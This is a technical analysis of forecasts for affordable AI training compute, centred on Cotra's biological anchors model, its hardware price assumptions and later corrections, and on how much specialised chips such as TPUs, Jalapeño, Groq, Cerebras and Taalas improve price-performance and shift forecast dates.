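| Ceiling on computation per dollar | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Growth in spending | Doubles about every two years at first |
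| Ceiling on spending | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Compute needed for a given result | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit |

Cotra chose 2.5 years as a compromise between two trends. Prices had fallen more slowly in the decade to 2018, which she took as a sign of diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

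If price-performance kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would reach the ceiling in about 2078. In the model, growth slows near the ceiling, so price-performance reaches it later.

For example, Cotra thought that in 2040 a developer would be willing to spend about $100 billion on the final training run. Price-performance would have doubled six times since 2025, to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, so $100 billion would buy 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms halve the computation required every three years from 2025, this would be equivalent to 32 times as much computation, or 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, with 2020 algorithms. That is almost enough for the short-horizon anchor, but the medium-horizon anchor requires nearly 400 times more.

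Over those 15 years, spending contributes a factor of 100, falling hardware prices a factor of 64 and algorithms a factor of 32. Hardware prices therefore account for about a third of the growth, measured in doublings.

Epoch AI reports that the full calculation gives an 8% chance that the necessary compute is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

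### What Cotra expected from specialised chips

Cotra's price trend includes gains from specialised chips. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her as expecting "a one-time ~6x improvement in the next ~5-10 years" from designing chips for deep learning.

The factor of six has two parts. Cotra estimated that moving data accounts for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and thought that chips with memory closer to the arithmetic could cut the total cost by a factor of about three. That may be slightly generous, because if moving data is 80% of the cost and falls to equal the cost of the arithmetic, the total falls by a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of two comes from calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

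*Transformative AI and Compute* lists all the improvements that Cotra could foresee over about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Manufacturers recover research costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Lower selling prices as designs stay current for longer | 2 |
| Economies of scale, with more specialisation and optimisation | 2 |
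| All combined | 144 |

The last three rows are about cheaper chips rather than better ones. Cotra reasoned that if progress in chipmaking slows, each design will sell for longer and its development cost will be spread over more chips. The final factor of two also includes specialisation, but she did not say how much it contributes.

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the model's 2.5 years. Without the six-fold gain from deep-learning chips, the gain would be 24-fold, or a doubling every 4.4 years. So her trend for the next two decades depends quite heavily on specialisation, even though she expected it to happen only once.

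Cotra did not think that known improvements to silicon could raise price-performance to her ceiling. Even after a 144-fold gain, it would have to rise by another factor of more than 10,000. She thought that new ideas for improving silicon, or a different kind of hardware, might close the gap. Some companies were already working on optical computing, which calculates with light. Three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing seemed further off.

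Cotra considered the hardware price forecast more likely to be "knowably mistaken" than any other number in her report. She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the industry's technical forecasts. She trusted the forecast for the years up to about 2040, and much less for later years.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 9.5 times as much. Hadshar quotes three reasons:

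- The original estimate used Nvidia's V100, but the A100 that replaced it gave two to three times as much computation per dollar.
- It used the rental price of about $1 an hour, while big companies paid two to three times less.
- It assumed that training achieved a third of a chip's peak speed, but utilisation had risen to about half.

The midpoints of the three correction ranges multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4. Only the first correction reflects better hardware, while the second depends on who buys the chip.

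Cotra's revised value was close to the actual one. An H100 gives about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation over four years, counting only the price of the chip. The average AI chip bought at the end of 2025 was 2.3 times as cost-effective, or 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Including the server and network would roughly halve both figures. But Google's TPU v6e gives 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar at the price Google pays, almost three times Cotra's revised value. She used one price for all developers, so her model leaves out this advantage.

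In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median for transformative AI forward to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Three changes mattered more than hardware prices: she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more confident in training with short horizons, and seen AI improve faster than she expected.

### The superforecasters' slower trend

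The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides an independent set of price forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. About 31 superforecasters answered each of the questions that match an input to Cotra's model, and Hadshar put their median answers into it:

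| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, later 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
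| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The 4.1-year figure is calculated from the superforecasters' median prices for 2024 and 2050, and the 90% range is 2.6 to 7.5 years.

The wording of the question explains some of the difference from Cotra. Participants had to forecast the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s "with a widely-used processor", using its retail price at launch. Google did not sell TPUs to other companies at the time, so they had no retail price, and a fall in their cost to Google would hardly have affected the answer. Using retail prices also excluded the bulk discounts that Cotra added in 2022. Hadshar says the superforecasters also left out improvements specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, because the question did not require them.

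This makes the 4.1 years a forecast of general-purpose price-performance. It is close to the 4.4 years that Cotra's own list gives without the factor of six for deep-learning chips. The two forecasts may therefore differ less on chipmaking than their headline numbers do. They did differ about the period after roughly 2040, mostly on whether optical computing or another new technology would bring prices down much further.

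One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty figures, and that many had used only an outdated Wikipedia article that omitted Nvidia's newest AI chips. As a result, some predicted future prices higher than those already available. By mid-2023, Epoch AI's estimate of current price-performance was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024.

Hardware prices explain less of the difference between Cotra's and the superforecasters' dates than spending does. For 2040, Cotra's original inputs give 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, 2.4 times the superforecasters' 1.0 × 10¹⁹. The superforecasters' rates imply that the largest training run that year would cost about $130 million, while Cotra's figure is $100 billion, more than 700 times as much.

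Most of the superforecasters would probably have rejected Cotra's model, so the date of 2090 is not their own view. They gave transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%.

### Models in which AI improves the hardware

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept the basic structure of Cotra's but added a feedback loop. Cotra chose the rate of price decline in advance, whereas in Davidson's model prices fall faster when more research goes into hardware, and AI can do a growing share of that research. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that the change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's model does not treat custom chips separately, because it combines all hardware progress into one figure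 for FLOP per dollar.

The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had the world's stock of AI computing power growing about 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and making more of them a factor of 1.65. It counted all chips in H100-equivalents, including those designed by Google and Amazon, so a custom chip adds to the total according to its speed, regardless of what its owner pays for it.

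The two ways of calculating training compute can be written as

$$\text{training FLOP}=\text{dollars spent}\times\text{FLOP per dollar}$$

$$\text{training FLOP}=\frac{\text{FLOP/s}}{\text{mm}^2}\times\text{mm}^2\text{ of chips made}\times\text{share used}\times\text{seconds}$$

Custom chips matter much more in the first equation than in the second. A company that pays Google's price for a TPU v7 gets 2.9 times as much peak computation per dollar as one that buys Nvidia's GB200, mostly because the supplier takes a smaller margin. In the first equation, this almost triples the training computation the company can afford. In the second, it can only change which company gets the chips, because a smaller margin doesn't increase the supply of silicon. The first equation suits a single developer with a fixed budget, while the second is better for the whole industry when the factories are full.

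The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since built a model that relies more on measurements of AI itself. It extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, then estimates how much effective compute it will take before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Hardware prices matter only as one cause of the growth in compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI needs to handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. In mid-2026, the group moved its forecast slightly earlier because of better evidence about AI's usefulness and revenue, rather than a new trend in chip prices.

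### What the forecasts got wrong

Many forecasters now think Cotra's median is about twenty years too late. A retrospective on Astral Codex Ten looks for the reason using a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements and projections.

| Input | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to spend | – | Close to the forecast |
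| FLOP per dollar | – | Close to the forecast |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Runs got longer |
| Compute used in training, growth per year | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress, growth per year | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute, growth per year | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 is the forecast of 3.6 divided by 1.3. That forecast probably averages over the rapid rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, since her inputs after 2025, multiplied together, give growth in effective compute of only about 2.3-fold a year.

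Effective compute grew about three times as fast each year as the two models implied. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 of this error and physical compute for a factor of 1.3. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, and spending, hardware prices and the length of training runs together account for the rest.

Hardware prices account for a small part of the error in Cotra's forecast. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 32% more computation each year. Epoch AI's long-run estimate for leading AI chips is 30% a year, which would make her price forecast almost exactly right. Its estimate for chips bought in 2023 to 2025 is 49%, which would mean she was too low by a factor of 1.13 a year, about a ninth of the total error.

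This comparison covers only growth rates, so it leaves out the error in Cotra's starting value. Her original figure for 2025 was nearly ten times too low, equivalent to slightly less than two years of progress at the 3.6-fold rate. This error in the price of computation is much too small to explain twenty years, and she had corrected it by 2022.

Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress was partly a matter of judgement. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered this to about 30% because she expected slower progress on general intelligence than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that progress depends strongly on the task, and Astral Codex Ten argues that AlexNet was an easy one with little left to improve. Even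 the unadjusted 68% is far below the 200% a year in Crox's comparison. A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised the problem in 2022, citing newer data that suggested a doubling every year.

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's model very close to current forecasts. That is a good result for the method, but matching other forecasts is weaker evidence than matching an event, and human-level AI had not arrived when the retrospective appeared in early 2026.

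The model's assumptions about hardware prices drew more criticism than they turned out to deserve. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, would continue indefinitely. This is fair for the model's later decades, which depend on a million-fold rise in price-performance. But if human-level AI arrives around 2030, almost none of that rise will have been necessary.

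Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the more lasting objection that Cotra used single values for the halving times of prices and compute requirements, instead of probability distributions that change over time. Her model was therefore too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

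## Is the gain from specialisation a single jump or a lasting trend?

Most of the gain so far came from steps that chip designers can take only once, such as using fewer bits per number and adding circuits for matrix arithmetic. Few such steps remain for training. Inference has more room for improvement, because memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does, and several companies have found ways around that limit.

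### How a fitted trend can hide a jump

A jump multiplies price-performance once and leaves its growth rate unchanged. A trend changes the growth rate itself. Suppose price-performance starts at *P*₀ and normally grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, it reaches

$$P_0\,J\,g^{t}\ \text{ with a single jump }J,\qquad P_0\,(g\,h)^{t}\ \text{ with extra growth }h\text{ every year}$$

A single jump can look like a lasting trend because it can take years to complete. Over roughly a decade, designers went from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Halving the bits about doubles the speed, so the three halvings together increased speed about eight times. Spread over ten years, that is a gain of about 23% a year (8^(1/10) ≈ 1.23), which stops once the change is complete.

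Suppose specialisation brings a single eightfold gain, spread over a decade, which is equivalent to 23% a year. If everything else improved by 20% a year, an analyst who fitted a curve to that decade would find growth of 1.20 × 1.23 ≈ 1.48, or 48% a year, and could not tell from the data that about half of it was temporary. Extrapolating the curve for another ten years would give a 50-fold improvement, when the true figure would be 6-fold. The forecast would be too high by a factor of eight, the size of the original jump.

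Something similar happened with real chips. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, which is growth of 60% a year. With 16-bit numbers on its ordinary cores, however, the H100 is only about 5.7 times as fast as the P100 (120 trillion operations a second against 21 trillion), so a dollar buys no more computation than it did in 2016. Using the H100's Tensor Cores raises computation per dollar to about 8 times the P100's, and switching them to 8-bit numbers doubles that to 16 times. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of specialisation, since Nvidia could have used the Tensor Cores' silicon for more ordinary cores.

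A long series of jumps also produces a trend while new ones keep coming. A forecast therefore depends on whether jumps of a similar size are still possible.

### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Dally broke down the 5,000-fold rise in peak inference speed from Nvidia's K20X of 2012 to the B200 of 2024. His factors actually multiply to 4,800. The last two columns follow from them:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Growth a year | Share of all doublings |
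|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 33% | 41% |
| Complex instructions, such as those for matrices | 12.5 | 23% | 30% |
| Better manufacturing | 3 | 10% | 13% |
| Skipping zeros in the weights | 2 | 6% | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | 2 | 6% | 8% |
| All combined | 4,800 | 103% | 100% |

Dally attributes a factor of 32 to shorter numbers, rather than 8, probably because a multiplier's area shrinks faster than the length of the numbers it handles. In his earlier table of silicon areas, an 8-bit integer multiplier has a twelfth of the area of a 32-bit one. The 23% a year in the example above is therefore a cautious estimate.

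Shorter numbers and complex instructions provided about 70% of the gain, and neither can add much more. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further" now that the common formats have 8 or 4 bits. By the usual rule, even 1-bit numbers, which can take only two values, would make a chip four times as fast. Instruction overhead has already fallen to about a fifth of the energy of a matrix operation.

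Using more silicon is repeatable but doesn't help much with price-performance, because the buyer pays for the extra silicon. The remaining source of improvement is manufacturing, which adds 10% a year. If that were the only source of progress, and newer processes cost no more per chip, price-performance would double every seven and a half years. This is a pessimistic floor, since it assumes no gains from new ideas.

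Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* quotes Dally as saying that complex instructions make GPUs "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" while keeping them programmable. Dally works for Nvidia, but if he is even roughly right, GPUs already have most of the gain from specialisation, and a buyer who switches to an ASIC won't get it again.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much specialised chips improve once designers have found a good layout. They split each improvement into two parts:

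$$\text{reported gain}=\text{gain from better transistors}\times\text{specialisation return}$$

To estimate the first part, they collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. From these they built a model that predicts a chip's potential from its manufacturing process, area, clock frequency and power. Any improvement that the model doesn't explain counts as specialisation return, which covers better circuit layouts, algorithms and software. They then applied the model to four tasks:

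| Task | Gain in speed | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding on ASICs | 64× | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Computer games on GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | 9–24× | Up to 6× |
| Bitcoin mining on ASICs | almost 600× | about 2× |

The fastest video decoder, for example, had about 36 times as many transistors as the slowest. After allowing for the extra transistors and better manufacturing, its design was no more effective than the one from 2006.

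Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field's youth, because researchers were still finding better ways to do the calculation. One FPGA design, for example, used the Winograd transform to reduce the number of multiplications in an image-recognition network. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these returns to level off as the field matured, as had already happened among the very fastest FPGA designs.

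The "wall" is the best performance that chips can reach after transistors stop improving, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed would happen at 5 nanometres (nm). They drew two curves through the best results so far, one that rises in proportion to the chips' physical potential and one that flattens. For neural networks on FPGAs, the curves gave a further 2.1- to 3.4-fold gain in speed and a 2.7- to 3.5-fold gain in energy efficiency.

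"The Accelerator Wall" placed the wall too early, since Google's TPU v7 and OpenAI's Jalapeño both use 3nm processes. Its GPU data also came from games and ended in 2017, so it missed Tensor Cores and the move to lower-precision numbers. But a Tensor Core is, in effect, a new kind of hardware inside a GPU, so those later gains fit the paper's broader finding that a new kind of hardware brings a one-time boost, after which progress depends mostly on transistors.

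### Bitcoin mining as a test case

Bitcoin mining shows what happens when designers specialise chips as far as they can. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's shared record. To win, a miner has to find an input for which SHA-256, a fixed scrambling function, gives an output below a target. The only practical method is to try inputs as fast as possible.

Bitcoin miners began with CPUs, moved to GPUs and then FPGAs, and soon replaced those with ASICs. According to Fuchs and Wentzlaff, for the same area of silicon, the best ASICs tried about 600,000 times as many inputs per second as an early CPU miner and almost 600 times as many as the first ASICs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a gain of roughly 1,000 times for the whole move from CPUs to the first ASICs.

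The 600-fold gain that followed came mostly from better transistors, which account for a factor of 300, while better designs account for a factor of only 2. The gain took about three and a half years, from the end of 2012 to mid-2016, which works out to roughly sixfold a year. The first mining ASICs used an old 130nm process, and the industry later went from 110nm to 28nm in 15 months. Once miners had caught up with the newest processes, they could improve only as fast as the chip factories did. In the last two years of the data, the specialisation return did not rise. The main new idea, a method called ASICBoost, gave a single improvement of 20%.

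AI chips should follow this pattern only in part. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, describes mining as a "confined" domain, where designers have little to optimise because the calculation is fixed and simple. A mining chip can't use shorter numbers, for instance, because a single wrong bit makes the output useless. Neural networks tolerate small errors, and their developers can change the model to suit the chip.

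Mining also needs hardly any data from memory, whereas a language model has billions of weights that must be read from it. A specialised AI chip therefore can't gain a factor of 1,000 from arithmetic alone, but its designers can look for savings in memory that weren't available to designers of mining chips.

### What is left to gain in arithmetic

John Hennessy of Stanford judged in January 2026 that the first decade of specialised chips was nearly over and the easy gains were "largely harvested". He thinks further progress needs new algorithms, models, chip designs and manufacturing technology together.

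Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, is more optimistic. In late 2024, he expected hardware to become another 10 times as efficient through better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving data less, with a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient and specialised models. He gave no dates, but if the hardware gain took twelve years, it would amount to 21% a year, compared with 81% a year for the energy efficiency of Nvidia's chips over the previous twelve years. He therefore seems to expect hardware to improve more slowly than in the past, unless the tenfold gain takes much less than twelve years.

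Some of the gain could come from number formats that represent values more accurately with the same number of bits. Dally showed that rounding to a 4-bit integer can change a value by up to 33%, while a 4-bit logarithmic format limits the error to 9%. The logarithmic format is only slightly more accurate than 4-bit floating point, which has a maximum error of 13%. It also turns multiplication into addition, which needs a much simpler circuit, but adding two numbers in this format is harder.

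Another method, VS-Quant, gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that a few large values don't reduce the precision of the small ones. Nvidia's 4-bit test chip using this method performed 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt on the language model BERT, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dally puts the H100's figure at 9 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

A commercial chip would gain much less than this tenfold difference suggests. The test chip measures only 0.15 square millimetres, and half of its input values were zeros. It also reached its best efficiency at its lowest voltage, where its clock probably runs at about a twelfth of its top speed. Running at that voltage saves electricity, but an owner would need about twelve times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time, which raises the purchase price.

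### When memory sets the limit

Faster arithmetic often doesn't make a language model faster. Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes). To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight, which is 140 gigabytes of data. Nvidia's B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory, so this takes

$$\frac{140\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}}=17.5\ \text{milliseconds}$$

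The user gets at most 57 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, which a B200 could finish in 0.06 milliseconds, so making its arithmetic circuits ten times as fast would not raise that limit.

With 4-bit weights, the chip reads only 35 gigabytes, and the limit rises to 229 tokens a second. Serving many users at once makes tokens cheaper but slows down each user's answer. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, which makes each token about 30 times as expensive.

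Memory has fallen further behind arithmetic. By Hennessy's figures, 16-bit speed rose 19-fold from the TPU v3 of 2018 to the TPU v7, while memory bandwidth rose only 8-fold. He also notes in his slides that SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself, is improving more slowly than arithmetic circuits as manufacturing advances.

### Separate chips for training and inference

Training mostly needs arithmetic, while producing tokens mostly needs memory bandwidth, so a chip for only one of them can leave out some of what the other requires. Google first split its TPUs this way in the eighth generation, with the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the 8i has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much SRAM as the previous generation. Google's engineers chose that amount of SRAM to hold the stored data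 of long conversations.

Google says the 8i gives 80% more performance per dollar than the TPU v7. According to Tom's Hardware, this figure applies to large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, when they have to respond quickly. Nvidia achieved about the same gain between the H100 and the GB200 without separating the two jobs, so Google's figure doesn't show that the separation itself contributed much.

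SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Google's claim that the TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times the TPU v7's performance per dollar in large-scale training. The 8t's peak speed is also 2.7 times the v7's, but only when 4-bit operations on the 8t are compared with 8-bit operations on the v7, which has no 4-bit mode. If Google's claim rests on the same comparison, a factor of 2 comes from another reduction in precision, and the remaining improvement is about 35%.

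Google has to pay for more designs, but it runs little risk of leaving chips idle, because both chips can do either job. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* already lists two more versions. The TPU 8tx is for secure inference and small training jobs, and the 8i Max has twice the 8i's computing speed, SRAM and memory bandwidth.

OpenAI's Jalapeño gives a better idea of what a chip can gain by doing only inference. Shan and colleagues compare its revised version with one of the two compute dies in Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which is similar in size and made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. Jalapeño performs 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second at 700 watts, and the Rubin die performs 17,500 trillion at 900 to 1,150 watts. That is 19 trillion operations per second per watt for Jalapeño and 15 to 19 trillion for the Rubin die.

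Jalapeño has a clearer lead in memory bandwidth per watt, with about twice that of a Rubin GPU. In total, Jalapeño reads 15.4 trillion bytes a second and a whole Rubin GPU reads 22 trillion, according to 3DTested. With a single user, Jalapeño produced more than 700 tokens a second on the large model DeepSeek R1. Specialising in inference seems to have roughly doubled OpenAI's memory bandwidth per watt but improved its arithmetic per watt only a little.

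### Keeping the model on the chip

Some companies do without high-bandwidth memory and keep the whole model on the chip. Groq and Cerebras store the weights in SRAM, while Taalas builds them into the circuits:

| System | Capacity | Speed for one user (tokens a second) | Price or cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3, a rack of 256 chips | 128 gigabytes | 3,400 (Gemma 4 31B) | $45 (target for trillion-weight models) |
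| Cerebras WSE-3, one wafer | 44 gigabytes | 1,800 (Llama 3.1 8B), 450 (Llama 3.1 70B) | $0.10 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Taalas HC1, one chip | 8 billion weights | 17,000 (Llama 3.1 8B) | $0.0075 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The number in each model's name is how many billion weights it has. The three systems ran models of different sizes, and the last column mixes selling prices with estimated costs, so only the figures for Llama 3.1 8B are roughly comparable.

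NVIDIA took over Groq in a $20 billion deal, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). According to NVIDIA's specification, a Groq 3 chip can read 150 trillion bytes a second from its SRAM, nearly seven times what a Rubin GPU can read from its memory. But the Groq chip holds only 500 megabytes, while Rubin holds 288 gigabytes. At 16 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example would need 280 Groq chips, more than one rack holds.

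The speed in the table comes from a benchmark by the firm Artificial Analysis, which Nvidia cites. With a context of 100,000 tokens, similar to a long session with an AI agent, the rack was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. Nvidia sells the chips as a supplement to its GPUs. According to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*, the GPUs process the context and the Groq chips generate the tokens. The target price of $45, reported by 3DTested, shows that Nvidia is targeting customers who will pay a lot for speed. It is about 200 times what a token cost on a B200 in the tests by Ibarra and colleagues, though they measured the cost of the hardware and used a different model.

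Cerebras avoids dividing the model among hundreds of chips by making one very large chip. Factories normally cut a wafer into many chips, and the printing equipment limits each one to 858 square millimetres. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and connects its 84 sections, as SemiAnalysis explains. The speeds in the table date from the launch of Cerebras's service. In *Cerebras Inference*, Willison (2024) reports receiving 1,833 tokens a second when he tried it.

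A single B200 could reach 57 tokens a second on the 70-billion-weight model, and Cerebras was about eight times as fast. In theory, eight B200s could match Cerebras if each read an eighth of the weights, but they would lose time exchanging results.

The main drawback of SRAM is its cost. Epoch AI estimates that a finished wafer for the B200 costs about $17,000. If Cerebras pays a similar price for its wafer, which holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, the memory costs about $390 per gigabyte, 26 times as much as high-bandwidth memory at $15. The true ratio is somewhat lower because the wafer also contains the arithmetic circuits. SRAM is therefore most attractive where users pay extra for fast answers. A developer who wants the cheapest tokens is usually better off with GPUs and large batches.

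### Building the model into the chip

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, takes specialisation furthest. Its first chip, the HC1, can run only one model, because the factory builds the weights into the circuits as read-only memory. Co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and does the related multiplication. The chip therefore uses no time or energy fetching weights. It still has some SRAM to hold users' conversations.

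In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports that the HC1 is nearly ten times as fast as the next fastest system, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The last two figures are believable because the card needs no advanced packaging and no high-bandwidth memory, which makes up almost half the manufacturing cost of a B200. The card draws about 200 watts. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts its cost per token at a thirteenth of what Cerebras charged for the same model in February 2026.

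But speed for a single user is a poor guide to total output. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, so a B200 running at its 8-bit peak could produce about 280,000 tokens a second across all its users. In practice it would produce far fewer, but probably still more than 17,000.

The HC1 also gives worse answers than a GPU running the same model, because its weights have only 3 or 6 bits. Taalas is going back to standard 4-bit numbers for its next generation, which supports Epoch AI's view that precision can't be reduced much further.

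Larger models would need many chips: DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would fill 84 HC1s. The next generation is due to hold 20 billion weights per chip, which would reduce the number to 34. For a system of about that size, Taalas has simulated 12,000 tokens a second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens. It planned to have a leading model running on the new chips by the end of 2026.

The drawback is that the owner can't switch to a better model without new chips. Owners can only adjust the existing model slightly, by adding a small set of extra weights in SRAM. Willison (2026) noted in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was already 19 months old when the chip appeared.

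Taalas has made producing a new chip for each model cheaper than it sounds. Only two of the chip's metal layers differ between models, and the company says it can go from a finished model to working cards in two months. It spent only $30 million developing its first product. Taalas also says that training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering a reasonable number of chips for it. At those costs, a developer could afford to replace the chips with every major release if enough people used each model before the next one arrived.

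AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. A mixed system could run a popular, stable model on fixed chips and everything else on programmable ones.

A company can make the jump to fixed weights only once. A chip that runs a single model has almost no flexibility left to give up, so later versions will have to improve mainly by fitting more weights onto the same area of silicon.

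## How far do cheaper chips move a forecast date?

If every AI developer could buy computation at a third of today's price, a system that needs a fixed amount of compute would become affordable only about a year earlier, because the supply of compute already grows about 2.5-fold a year, mostly through higher spending. Custom chips have had a much smaller effect so far, because they account for only a small part of spending and need the same scarce memory and factory capacity as GPUs.

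### Converting a price cut into years

Suppose developers can afford an amount of compute *C* today, the amount grows by a factor *g* each year, and the system needs an amount *T*. After *t* years, growth has closed the gap. A one-time price cut by a factor of *k* multiplies the affordable compute by *k*, which shortens the wait to *s* years:

$$C\,g^{t}=T,\qquad k\,C\,g^{s}=T$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives *k* = *g*^(*t*−*s*), so the date moves forward by

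$$t-s=\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

The time saved does not depend on the threshold *T*. A threefold price cut brings the forecast date forward by as long as ordinary growth takes to triple the supply of compute, whether the system needs ten times today's compute or a million times.

| What grows | Growth a year | Gain from a 3-fold cut | Gain from a 1.6-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance alone, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32× | 4.0 years | 1.7 years |
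| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4.5× | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |
| Effective compute, which includes better algorithms | 10.7× | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |

The last column shows what happens when only some buyers switch. If 30% of spending moves to chips that are three times as cost-effective, average price-performance rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times its old level.

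Actual adoption has been lower than that. Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e raised average price-performance by about 7% at the end of 2025, equivalent to just under four weeks of progress at 2.5-fold annual growth. By the third quarter of 2026, custom chips probably provided almost a quarter of new capacity. If they were 2.9 times as cost-effective as the GPUs, they accounted for about 9% of spending and raised the average by 18%, equivalent to about two months of progress.

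Even these figures slightly overstate the effect, because a lower price applies only to new chips. In a fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year, the past year's purchases make up 60% of the total. A year after a threefold price cut, the fleet would be 2.2 times as large as it would have been without the cut.

The effect of a lasting increase in the growth rate, by contrast, depends on how far away the threshold is. If price-performance grew by 49% a year instead of 30%, total growth in compute would rise from 2.5-fold to about 2.9-fold a year. A system that needs 1,000 times today's compute would then arrive in 6.6 years instead of 7.5.

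### Which growth rate applies?

The right value of *g* depends on whose compute matters. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

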